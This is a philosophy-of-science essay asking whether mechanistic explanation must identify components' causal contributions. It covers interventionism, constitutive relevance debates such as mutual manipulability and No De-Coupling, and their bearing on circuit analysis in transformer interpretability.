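# Does Mechanistic Explanation Require Identifying the Causal Contributions of Components?

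## Mechanistic explanation and three senses of causal contribution

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing its parts, what the parts do and how they fit together. For example, physiologists explain a nerve impulse by describing how ion channels open and close in a cell's membrane. Starting in the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists developed an account of this kind of explanation from case studies, mostly in biology and neuroscience. They agree that such an explanation must include parts and activities. Whether it must also identify what each part causally contributes is less clear, partly because people use "causal contribution" in at least three different senses.

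### What a mechanism is

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave one of the most cited definitions. A mechanism, they wrote, consists of "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", which run from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what the things do. When one nerve cell signals to another, the transmitter molecule and the receptor are entities, and binding is an activity. The definition includes both because, on their view, a thing causes nothing just by being there. Penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia by what it does. Organisation covers where the entities sit, which way they face, and the order, rate and duration of their activities.

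Stuart Glennan's minimal definition is weaker. He defines a mechanism as parts that act and interact, organised in a way that makes them "responsible for" the phenomenon. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, note that philosophers have broadly adopted this definition. It doesn't require regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. The 2015 version of the same entry has Glennan's older wording, in which the parts "produce" the phenomenon. "Produce" suits a process with an end product, such as a protein, better than it suits a standing capacity, such as working memory, while "responsible for" is loose enough to cover both.

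In the example of a mantel clock, the phenomenon (the behaviour of the whole to be explained) is that the hands go round at a steady rate. The entities include a coiled spring, a train of gears, a pendulum, and a catch that engages the last gear. These entities perform activities: the spring pushes, the gears turn, the pendulum swings, and the catch lets one tooth go by at each swing. The mechanism also needs organisation, because the clock keeps time only if the gears mesh and the catch moves in step with the pendulum. A component is an entity that belongs to the mechanism, together with its activity. Which parts are components depends on the phenomenon, so the clock's wooden case is not a component of the mechanism for timekeeping, though it might well be a component of the mechanism for how loudly the clock chimes.

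The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a clock with a sandpile to illustrate William Wimsatt's distinction between mechanisms and aggregates. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains. Stirring the pile doesn't change its mass, and adding a grain increases it by exactly the mass of that grain. Anyone with a scale can therefore work out a grain's share of the total. But it isn't obvious that the pendulum supplies any definite share of the clock's timekeeping.

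### Earlier causes and working parts

Wesley Salmon, whose work in the 1980s prepared the way for the new mechanists, distinguished two aspects of causal explanation. An etiological explanation traces the causal history of a phenomenon, while a constitutive explanation describes the causal structure inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an expanding balloon. The etiological explanation is that the balloon's temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules in it move faster and strike the wall harder. The distinction also applies to memory research. Explaining how children become able to recall past events requires a history that includes brain development and conversations with parents, whereas explaining how people encode such events requires describing the working parts involved.

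An etiological explanation can be decent even if it cites only one cause, as when a doctor explains a lung cancer by citing smoking and leaves out the biology in between. A constitutive explanation cannot omit the mechanism in this way. The gas law, for example, is a true generalisation about heated balloons, but it only restates the phenomenon and does not describe what happens inside the balloon.

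Constitutive explanation still involves causes, because components act on one another. In a clock, for example, the pendulum's swing moves the catch, which frees the gear. But Ross and Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, observe that philosophers generally treat the relation between a component and the whole as non-causal. It does sound odd to say that a clock's gears cause the clock's running when their turning is part of its running. We can avoid this oddity by describing the mechanism as a process that goes from an input to an output, with the components in between. A component is then a cause of the output in the ordinary sense. This is the natural way to describe a neural network that takes in text and outputs a prediction.

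### Woodward's account of causes

Mechanists do not agree on what causation is. Machamer and colleagues held that to cause something is to engage in a productive activity, such as pushing or binding, and saw no need for a general law or theory behind these activities. Craver later drew on James Woodward's interventionist account, which experiments on neural networks fit closely.

On Woodward's account, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. "Intervention" must be defined carefully. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't produce one, because air pressure drives both the reading and the storm. Drug trials can mislead in a subtler way. Patients who take a useless pill may recover because they expect to, in which case giving the drug changes recovery through their expectations rather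 than through the drug itself.

Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out four conditions that exclude such cases. An intervention on X with respect to Y must alone determine the value of X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X. Whatever causes the intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Causes of Y that are not on the path through X must stay as they were. Philosophers call a change that meets all four conditions an "ideal" or "surgical" intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes setting X to the value x as do(X = x), which distinguishes this from observing that X has that value.

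On this view, a good explanation answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Salmon's example of a bad explanation is that a man did not get pregnant because he took birth control pills. He would not have gotten pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain the outcome.

Interventions can also be used to measure the size of a causal effect. The effect of moving X from x′ to x is the value Y would take under do(X = x) minus the value it would take under do(X = x′), in the same background conditions. If Y = aX + U, where U stands for everything else, then raising X by one unit changes Y by a, whatever the value of U. But if Y = XZ, raising X by one unit changes Y by Z, which could be ten or zero. Woodward concludes that, outside the simple linear case, the size of X's effect on Y has to be relative to the values of the other causes.

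### Role, relevance and magnitude

A question about a component's causal contribution may be a question about its role. Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional analysis*, used the example of an assembly line. The line can turn out its product because the worker or machine at each point can do a certain task, and because the tasks come in a certain order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is whichever capacity we appeal to when we explain what the line can do. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be his function with respect to another. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump rather than to make noise, because pumping helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen, and the noise doesn't.

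Cummins put all this in terms of roles and capacities. Later writers rephrased it in terms of contributions. The 2015 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for example, describes a function as the contribution a component makes to the overall capacity of the system, where "contribution" refers to what the component does, not how much it adds.

Someone may also want to know whether a part belongs to the mechanism at all, which is a yes-or-no question about constitutive relevance. In a footnote, Cummins gives the example of glial cells, which surround and support the neurons. They are certainly part of the brain, but he thought there was some question whether they were part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it. Being inside the system does not settle whether a part is relevant, and neither does correlation. Blood flow in the brain rises while people work at a mental task, but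 that alone does not make it part of how they do the task. Philosophers still argue over the right criterion. The best-known candidate, Craver's mutual manipulability, relies on interventions both from part to whole and from whole to part.

Magnitude is how much of an effect we credit to a component, and a ranking puts components in order of magnitude. Woodward's difference between two interventions is one way to measure it. Components with equal magnitude can have very different roles, as in the clock. Removing the spring stops the hands, while removing the catch lets the spring unwind in a rush. Either removal ends timekeeping, so a score based on the damage done by removal is the same for both parts. A drop of oil on a pivot also has a role, but it might change the clock's rate by only a few seconds a day, and a person could learn a great deal about how clocks work before hearing of it.

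(Numbers can enter a mechanistic explanation without being magnitudes in this sense. How fast the pendulum swings is a quantity, and nobody could leave it out of a full description of the clock, since rate and duration are part of what Machamer and colleagues mean by organisation. But it is not a share of the result.)

Whether a mechanistic explanation must identify causal contributions depends on which sense of "contribution" is meant. If it means the components' roles, the answer is almost automatically yes. Machamer and colleagues held that a missing activity leaves a gap in the explanation. A list of parts with no account of what they do is not an explanation. Requiring causal relevance is hardly more controversial, though relevance may be hard to test for, because someone who cannot tell the components from irrelevant parts has not yet found the mechanism.

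The dispute is sharpest over magnitude. Neither Machamer and colleagues' definition nor Glennan's mentions how much each part contributes, and it seems possible to understand a clock perfectly well without assigning the spring a percentage. But an interventionist can reply that causes matter to explanation because of the difference they make, and that a description that treats the oil and the spring as equally important omits something true and probably useful.

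A remark by Cummins helps explain why the clock and the sandpile are opposite cases. He thought that analysing a system into functions is most useful when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole and different in kind from it, so that the explanation rests on how they are organised. As organisation matters less, there is less point in assigning functions to the parts. In a sandpile it matters very little, so the grains have no roles worth describing, even though their shares are easy to assign.

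### Transformers and circuits

The dispute bears on practice in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for mechanisms inside trained neural networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) hold that the field's ultimate goal is mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Each position in the sequence has a residual stream, a list of numbers that components read and update by addition. Among these components, attention heads bring information to a position from earlier ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information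 at each position separately.

A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, describe it as the small mechanism the model actually uses. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it more cautiously as any sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance on a task, and they accept that the result depends on the method.

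Researchers find circuits by intervening on components. Ablation removes a component's influence by fixing its activation (its numerical output) at zero, an average, or a value from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) expresses *mean ablation*, which uses an average, in Pearl's notation as a do-intervention on the circuit. If a circuit is faithful, the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it.

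Makou and colleagues study a copying task in which the prompt contains A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C again, and the model should predict D. Activation patching on this task takes three runs. The first uses the original prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the clue. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's activation with the one stored from the other run. Putting an activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. The score is the change in the output, for instance in the logit of D.

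That score measures the size of a component's effect. Identifying the component's role takes further work, and researchers often name components after their roles. Examples are the "previous token heads" and "name mover heads" that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022 and that *APP* (2025) cites as interpretable types. A previous token head attends to the token just before the current one, and a name mover head copies a person's name towards the output, but the two could have the same patching score.

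## How to test whether a component belongs to a mechanism

Before anyone can say what a component does or how much it matters, they need some reason to think it belongs to the mechanism. Philosophers have argued over what counts as a good reason, mostly with examples from neuroscience. One favourite example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use throughout *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. When the worm is touched on the head, it backs away. Neuroscientists know all of its neurons and how they connect, and can follow this response from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backwards.

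The worm also contains a gut and many neurons with other functions. What would show that ALML is a component of the mechanism for backing away and the gut isn't?

### Mutual manipulability

Most of the debate goes back to Carl Craver's mutual manipulability account in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). It gives three conditions that together suffice for constitutive relevance: the candidate is a part of the system, some ideal intervention on the part's activity changes the activity of the whole, and some ideal intervention on the activity of the whole changes the part's activity. If φ is the part's activity and ψ is the activity of the whole, then setting φ to φ₁ gives ψ the value f(φ₁), and setting ψ to ψ₁ gives φ the value g(ψ₁). The functions f and g can have any shape, as long as changing one activity changes the other.

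Craver drew these conditions from three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists were already running. In an inhibitory experiment, a researcher destroys or silences ALML, touches the worm's head and checks whether it still backs away. In a stimulation experiment, she delivers current to ALML without touching the head and looks for the same movement. Both are bottom-up experiments. In a top-down experiment, she touches the head to make the worm back away and records from ALML as it does.

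Top-down and bottom-up tests rule out different kinds of non-components. The rise in blood flow in the brain during a mental task passes a top-down test, but Craver excluded it because preventing the rise would not prevent anyone from doing the task. The heartbeat passes a bottom-up test but fails a top-down one. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, recounts Craver's example of a task in which people complete a word from its first few letters. Nobody can do this without a beating heart, but getting someone to complete words doesn't change how the heart beats, so Craver classed the heartbeat as a background condition.

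Craver also said that a component is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions. His official statement leaves open what to conclude when it fails in only one, yet he ruled out both blood flow and the heartbeat because of a single failure each. This apparently small inconsistency comes up again later in the dispute.

### Why nobody can intervene on the whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that an "ideal intervention on the activity of the whole" is impossible. Their example is a mimosa plant, which folds its leaves at a touch, but the argument applies equally to the worm.

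A worm cannot back away differently unless some of its parts do something different. In philosophers' terms, the behaviour of the whole supervenes on the behaviour of the components. A researcher might tap the worm's head to intervene on the backing away and see what happens to ALML. The tap changes the worm's behaviour, so by supervenience it must also change at least one component. The experiment can show something about ALML only if ALML is among the components that change. In that case, the tap causes both the backing away and the firing of ALML.

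The causal arrows could run in three ways. The tap might cause the backing away, which then causes ALML to fire. The tap might instead cause ALML to fire, which then causes the backing away. Or the tap might cause both along separate paths.

Either of the first two arrangements makes a part and its whole cause and effect. Most mechanists reject that because causes have to be distinct from their effects. In David Lewis's example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak the first half of it. Likewise, ALML's firing is part of the process of backing away, so it can't be an effect of that process.

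The remaining possibility is that the tap reaches the worm's behaviour and ALML by separate paths. But an ideal intervention on one thing with respect to another must affect the second only through the first, and a tap that reaches ALML by its own path breaks this rule. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it affects more than its target. The same reasoning applies to any other way of making the worm back away. If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a component, then neither the worm's behaviour nor the behaviour of anything else has components.

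The argument does not rule out bottom-up interventions. Supervenience means that the whole cannot change unless some part does, but a part may well change while the whole stays the same. There is therefore no general obstacle to intervening on ALML alone.

Several philosophers have tried to avoid this problem. Bert Leuridan accepted that parts and wholes cause each other, which commits him to causal loops that run instantaneously up and down between levels. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention so that changing a whole may also change the parts on which it supervenes. Baumgartner and Gebharter replied that if the definition of a cause is relaxed to match, parts and wholes that respond to each other again count as each other's causes. Craver and Bechtel had already offered a better clue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (2007). They argued that when scientists talk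 of a whole acting on its parts, they are mixing an ordinary causal claim, which stays within one level, with a claim about what makes up what.

### Matched interlevel experiments

In their 2021 paper, Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can ideally intervene on a whole with respect to its own part, but they reply that experimenters never did. The researcher who taps the worm's head intervenes on the tap, which comes before ALML fires, and ALML fires before the worm has backed away. Because these are three distinct events, one can cause the next without any part causing its whole.

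They therefore treat the phenomenon as a process from input to output, so that finding the components of backing away means finding what lies between the touch and the backward movement. They replace mutual manipulability with a criterion named "matched interlevel experiments", which has four conditions:

1. When a researcher produces the input while preventing or inhibiting the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
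2. When a researcher stimulates the part's activity, the output occurs.
3. When a researcher produces the input and the output follows, the part's activity occurs too.
4. The activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity recorded in the top-down experiment, and the two sets of values overlap.

Together these are sufficient to establish that the part is a component. The old requirement that the candidate be a part of the system no longer applies.

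The fourth condition, matching, is new, and an example shows why it is needed. Suppose that brushing a worm's head with a hair makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts. A researcher then drives the same neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. She could report that touch "activates" the neuron and that "activating" the neuron makes the worm turn. But "activate" refers to a different activity in each case, and the steady train may never occur in a worm that has only been touched.

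Quantities can mislead in the same way. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire extremely fast can poison and kill it. But brushing doesn't kill the neuron, because it never pushes the firing rate near the lethal range. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much overlap is enough. The condition is still sensible, and it also applies to neural networks. Patching gives a component an activation that it took on some other input, while setting the activation to zero may give it a value that it never reaches in normal use.

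Craver and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, and that experiments of this kind detect it. A component is causally between the input and the output when the input helps cause the component's activity, and that activity helps cause the output. Statisticians call this causal mediation, in which one variable affects another partly or wholly through a third.

Betweenness is hard to define. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to do so using probabilities, so that an intermediate event makes the outcome more likely. Wesley Salmon objected that some outcomes happen through events that made them less likely. If a kicked football bounces off the referee's head into the goal, the bounce is clearly between the kick and the goal, even if a ball that hits the referee usually goes elsewhere. Craver and colleagues side with Salmon and hold that betweenness depends on production,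 so they treat the results of interventions as evidence that something is a component, not as what makes it one.

### A spare kidney and a bottom bracket

The distinction between the evidence and the fact matters because there are components that the four conditions miss. Craver and colleagues describe two.

A person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone. Normally both do. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the system is under heavy strain. Each kidney therefore fails the inhibition condition, even though it was helping to regulate the concentration until it was removed. The same problem arises in language models, where backup heads take over from disabled ones. It may also arise in the worm example. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, points out that a harsh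 touch activates a group of the worm's sensory neurons in parallel, some of which may be redundant.

The other case is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the two pedal cranks. The input is pushing on the pedals and the output is moving forward. If you remove or bend the bracket, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle forward, so the inhibition condition holds. But you can't stimulate the bracket, because nothing you do to it will drive the bicycle the way turning the spindle by hand will. A top-down experiment doesn't detect the bracket's role either, because the bracket works by staying unchanged while the pedals turn.

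Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism relies on stable structures like this. Touching the worm does not bring ALML into existence, and a nerve impulse does not alter the structure of the neurotransmitter that passes the signal on. Neither failure is a problem for their account, because they offer the four conditions as sufficient, not necessary. A researcher may also appeal to the order of events or to anatomy. For example, if two neurons don't connect, one can't be signalling directly to the other.

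### What the new test cannot exclude

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think that this retreat defeats the purpose of the original account. By Craver's 2007 standard, a good explanation in neuroscience describes all and only the relevant components. Applying that standard requires a way to exclude things that aren't components. But if the four conditions are merely sufficient, failing one of them doesn't rule a candidate out. Blood flow and a kidney both fail the inhibition condition, yet Craver can no longer conclude from this that blood flow is not a component, only that it hasn't yet been shown to be one.

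This bears on the debate about whether devices outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. Some who think they can have adopted matched interlevel experiments as a neutral way to settle it. I think Baumgartner and Casini are plainly right that the test can't be neutral, since it can support counting a device as a part but can never rule one out.

They also argue that the new criterion turns constitutive explanation into ordinary causal explanation. Tapping the worm's head changes the input, and silencing ALML may change the output. But if the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, neither intervention changes it. You would have to rewire the worm's brain to do that. The remaining problem is to find the causes that lie between one variable and another, and researchers already have well-developed methods for doing so.

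Another complaint, from Baumgartner and Casini, is that betweenness is ambiguous. It might just mean being on a causal path, so that the input makes some difference to the component and the component makes some difference to the output. In that case, one of the two bottom-up experiments is unnecessary, and so is matching. They illustrate this with a case in which the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone below that threshold, there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but the drug never affects hair growth.

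Presumably Craver and colleagues want the effect to get through. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which all four conditions hold but the effect does not get through. Their case is abstract, but we can illustrate it with an imaginary worm that has three bodily states. The worm has a neuron and a second pathway, which responds to touch in all three states.

- In the first state the neuron fires whether or not anyone touches the worm, and the worm needs both this firing and the second pathway in order to back away. Silencing the neuron stops the movement.
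- In the second state touch doesn't reach the neuron, but stimulating it is enough to make the worm back away.
- In the third state touch does make the neuron fire, but the second pathway alone controls the movement.

A researcher who happened to silence the neuron in the first state, stimulate it in the second and record from it in the third would get a positive result every time, with matching values, even though touch does not move the worm through that neuron in any state.

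The problem this case raises looks fixable. The case depends on running the experiments in different states, so requiring the state to stay the same would rule it out. Baumgartner and Casini more or less say this, since they recommend blocking the second pathway, keeping the background stable and testing whether the input still makes a difference.

The bracket is a harder problem because pedalling has no effect on it, so it is difficult to see how it could be *causally* between pedalling and moving, even if it is in the right place at the right time. If Craver and colleagues widened the definition to include anything that affects how well pedalling moves the bicycle, gravity and mild weather would be components of cycling too. They could exclude these by limiting the candidates to parts of the bicycle, but they have just dropped the requirement that a component be part of an acting system.

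### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they first published in 2017, called No De-Coupling. It defines components using the same fact that defeated mutual manipulability, which is that you can't change the whole without changing some component. Every cause of the whole's behaviour is therefore also a cause of at least one component's behaviour. Someone who keeps looking for a cause that affects one without the other should eventually find it if the two are merely correlated, but never will if they are a whole and its components.

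An activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions. Parthood requires that whenever the activities in the set occur together, they are a spatiotemporal part of an occurrence of the phenomenon. Coupling requires that every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, is also a cause of at least one member of the set. Minimality requires that coupling fails if any member is removed. The fourth condition, which gives the theory its name, is that coupling still holds however many more variables researchers add to the study.

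An example of Krickel's helps to show why the set must have no redundant members. Hitting a moving car with an enormous hammer stops the car and smashes the windshield, but the windshield is not a component of the mechanism for driving. Krickel objected that Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier version of the theory, which had no minimality condition, could not exclude the windshield. Adding the condition seems to exclude it. The hammer also affects the parts that make the car go, so the windshield adds nothing to a set that already contains them. Nor can it replace one of them, because the brakes can stop the car without affecting the windshield.

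On this theory both kidneys are components, though perhaps as members of different minimal sets. The bracket is not a component, Baumgartner and Casini argue, because it and the bicycle's movement vary independently and so share no causes. This argument is a little hasty. By their own account rust can increase the friction in a bracket, and the bracket influences the movement, which would make rust a cause of both. They might do better to say that rust affects the movement only through the spindle, so that the bracket, like the windshield, is carried along without contributing to the movement.

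Unlike matched interlevel experiments, the theory distinguishes components from everything else. But researchers can never conclusively establish that something is a component, because however many causes they have examined, the next might break the coupling. Nor can they conclusively rule a part out, since a part that fails in one set may belong to another that nobody has tried. Baumgartner and Casini accept this and describe the inference as inductive. Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way. In *Constitutive relevance and interlevel experiments*, Serban and Holm (2018) examined research on memory and concluded that the theory describes that research better than mutual manipulability does.

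### What an intermediate variable explains

If Baumgartner and Casini are right, components as Craver and colleagues now understand them are simply intermediate causes. In *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, Weinberger (2017) had already considered whether this would be a problem, in response to Totte Harinen, who proposed an earlier version of the betweenness idea.

Weinberger agrees that on such a view there is no special kind of explanation that runs between levels. If variable X causes Y and Y causes Z, we can call the whole chain C. Y is then a part of C, and C neither causes Y nor is an effect of it. "Part-whole relationships are cheap", as he puts it, because we created this one just by naming the chain, and naming the chain doesn't explain anything.

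But the variable between X and Z, whether or not anyone calls it a component, does explain under what conditions X will go on producing Z. Weinberger's example is a drug that lowers cholesterol and, as a side effect, raises blood pressure. The researchers suspect that the drug works better in people with high blood pressure, and are considering whether to develop a second drug to prevent the side effect.

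To decide, they need to know how much the first drug would lower cholesterol if each patient's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug, not how much it lowers cholesterol overall. Statisticians call this the natural direct effect. If it is zero, the first drug lowers cholesterol only by raising blood pressure, and a second drug that keeps blood pressure down would cancel its effect on cholesterol. Similarly, someone who knows the steps between touching the worm and its backing away has a good chance of predicting whether it will still back away when a chemical blocks one of its neurotransmitters, which they couldn't do if they knew only that touch makes it back away.

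This test works only if the intermediate variable is set to the value the input would give it. Suppose you want to know whether closing a refrigerator door turns off the light by pressing a button. You leave the door open and press the button with your finger, which puts the button in the state the closed door would put it in. If the button had some third position, you would learn nothing about the door by putting the button there. This requirement is very close to the matching condition, and the need to reproduce what the input would have done is a clearer reason for it than the one Craver and colleagues give.

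Weinberger leaves open whether another account could show that mechanistic explanation is a distinct kind of explanation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, is less hopeful. She examines classic experiments on the nerve impulse and finds that they meet the formal requirements of matched interlevel experiments and establish causal mediation, but that nothing in them needs to be interpreted as constitution. In her view, mechanistic research gets its explanatory power from skilful investigation of complicated causal structures.

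### Membership without a ranking

Kistler maintains that mechanisms have levels. He objects that if a mechanism is one causal chain from touch to movement, the chain cannot show that the opening of an ion channel is part of a neuron's firing rather than a step before or after it. He would build a causal model for each candidate part, then use what is known about places and times to work out which parts make up which. But he also insists that experiments directly provide information only about causes. No De-Coupling supports this last point even though it defines constitution as a non-causal relation, because everything a researcher would do to apply the definition consists of looking for causes.

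So whichever account is correct, we learn something about how ALML is causally related to other things when we show that it is a component. In that sense, a mechanistic explanation depends on the causal contributions of components, because without evidence about them nobody would know which components to include.

None of these accounts requires ranking components, though. Any change in the output, large or small, satisfies the inhibition condition. The matching condition involves quantities, but it compares one component's values in two experiments, not one component with another. Minimality concerns whether coupling fails when a member is removed from the set, not how badly it fails. Weinberger's researchers do want a number, but they want it to decide about a second drug. They couldn't use it to divide the credit in any simple way, because the effect through blood pressure and the effect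 that bypasses it need not add up to the drug's total effect.

Because measurements are noisy, researchers may miss a component with a tiny effect. They often set a threshold and ignore whatever falls below it, which is reasonable when there are thousands of candidates and not much time. But the threshold is their own addition, and a component can fall below it and still belong to the mechanism. A physiologist who removed kidneys one at a time, and counted only organs whose removal made a large difference, would exclude both kidneys, because each can largely compensate for the loss of the other.

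## Must a complete explanation say what difference each component makes?

Someone who knows which parts belong to a mechanism must still decide how much to say about them. A physiologist explaining how a nerve slows the heart might describe only what the nerve does to the muscle, step by step. She might also work out how far the heart rate would fall if the nerve fired twice as often. Philosophers disagree about whether her explanation would be incomplete without this information.

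### Describing what the parts do

Machamer, Darden and Craver thought that describing the activities was enough. Bogen (2007), in *Causally productive activities*, defends this view with an idea from Elizabeth Anscombe. She held that we understand the abstract word "cause" only because we already understand more specific words such as "scrape", "push" and "burn". If a tent collapses when the wind gets up, this is more than a coincidence because the wind blew the tent down. On Bogen's reading, that fact does not depend on any general fact about causation.

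Bogen applies the idea to Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. He agrees with Woodward that the pills don't explain why the man doesn't get pregnant, but he reaches this conclusion by describing what the pills do. One chemical suppresses the hormones that release an egg, another thickens cervical mucus so that sperm can't get through, and another makes the lining of the womb unsuitable for a fertilised egg. A man has no ovaries or womb for these chemicals to act on. Bogen adds that anyone who knows enough to judge the counterfactual about what would have happened without the pills could decide from these facts alone whether the pills explain anything.

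This is a persuasive account of how we find out that the pills are irrelevant, but a less persuasive account of what makes them irrelevant. The pills do act in a man's body, where they dissolve in his stomach and travel through his blood. Bogen says the man doesn't get pregnant because his parts cannot perform the activities "they would have to engage in to produce pregnancy", which looks very much like a claim about what would have to be different.

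A critic may also ask how to tell a real activity from a spurious one. Bogen thinks there is no general test and that scientists settle the question case by case, as they did with inhibitory nerves. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, Eduard and Heinrich Weber showed that stimulating the vagus nerve damps the heart's contractions, but nobody knew what the nerve was doing to damp them. T. L. Brunton thought nerve impulses interfered with each other like rays of light. William McDougall thought one nerve drained force from another, much as opening one water channel lowers the pressure in the next. Charles Sherrington rejected the interference theory because nerve impulses are not the right sort of waves. A satisfactory account, which involved neurotransmitters and ion channels, took decades more.

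By Woodward's standard, the Webers had already found a cause, because they could intervene on the nerve and watch the heart slow. But "inhibit" was what Craver calls a filler term, a word that stands in for an activity without describing it. The example gives Bogen's side some support, because someone can know that a part makes a difference, and even how large a difference, while having very little idea how the mechanism works.

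Bogen (2001), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Causality*, attacks Woodward more directly, arguing that we have good causal explanations of chaotic effects even though these effects do not depend on their causes in the regular way Woodward requires. Woodward could reply that the equations for a chaotic system may still determine what would follow from each change, even if nobody can calculate it. The example is therefore better evidence that researchers needn't state the dependence than that no dependence exists.

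Effects with several simultaneous causes pose a difficulty for Bogen's side. Persson argues in *Mechanism-as-activity and the threat of polygenic effects* that they threaten any account based on activities alone. Suppose two people push equally hard on opposite sides of a door, so it stays still. Both pushes help explain why the door doesn't move, but the door itself isn't doing anything.

Stuart Glennan agrees only partly with Bogen. He explains causation in terms of mechanisms, so that, roughly, one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. But Bogen notes that in 2002 Glennan also required a lawful regularity that supports counterfactuals. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver 2023) lists him among the mechanists who treat causes as difference-makers.

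### Describing what would change

For Woodward, a list of parts and activities explains an outcome only if it helps us work out how the outcome would have differed had they been different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Lauren Ross give the example of a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the field around the wire is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

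where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this formula from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. With Coulomb's law they can also work out the field around a wire bent into a loop. Painting the wire changes nothing, so its colour doesn't belong in the explanation.

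Anyone who has this formula knows what difference each factor makes, but not whether charge or distance matters more, because that depends on how far we imagine changing each one. Elliott Sober distinguishes how much difference each factor makes from how much of the field it is responsible for.

For Woodward, a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it so far that it breaks. The rule explains the force within its range, though a rule with a wider range would let us answer more questions.

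An explanation can meet Woodward's requirement without describing a mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Siegel and Craver make a similar point about the gas law. It describes no mechanism, but it helps to explain why a balloon popped when someone heated it with a hair dryer, because we can use it to work out how the volume would have differed at another temperature. They think Woodward's account explains what makes a cause relevant, and that an account of mechanisms is needed alongside it when the question is what happens inside a system.

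The two views are often hard to tell apart in the laboratory. The Webers lacked an account of the steps between the nerve and the heart. Bogen would describe these steps as further activities and Woodward as further variables with their own what-if questions, but a physiologist would probably run the same experiments either way. The views differ when a part is active but the outcome would have been the same without it, as with one of two healthy kidneys. Bogen can include the kidney simply because it filters blood, while Woodward, to include it, has to find some condition under which losing it would matter.

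### Removing what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with the causal influences that physics describes, without taking a side on what causation is, and then selects those that made a difference to the event being explained. He calls this the kairetic account.

Suppose he wants to explain why a window broke. He would start with true premises about everything that physically influenced the breaking, and derive from them that the window broke. The derivation has to follow the direction of the causes, from the throw to the breakage. The premises might include that a rock weighing 500 grams hit the pane at 12 metres per second, that the pane was 3 millimetres thick, and that a passing truck exerted a tiny gravitational pull on the rock.

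Strevens would then test each premise by removing it. If we leave out the truck, it still follows that the window broke, so the truck goes. If we leave out the rock, the conclusion no longer follows, so something about the rock has to stay. But the premise about the rock is more precise than necessary. We only need the rock to have been heavy and fast enough to break glass of that thickness. When we can't remove or weaken anything else without losing the conclusion, the remaining premises describe the difference-makers.

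Which factors stay in the explanation depends on what we are explaining. If we had asked why the window broke into exactly those pieces, we would have to put the rock's exact weight and speed back in, and perhaps the truck as well. Either way, the procedure determines only whether a factor stays or goes. It may leave a threshold in the explanation, such as how hard a rock must hit to break the pane, but it doesn't rank the rock above or below the glass.

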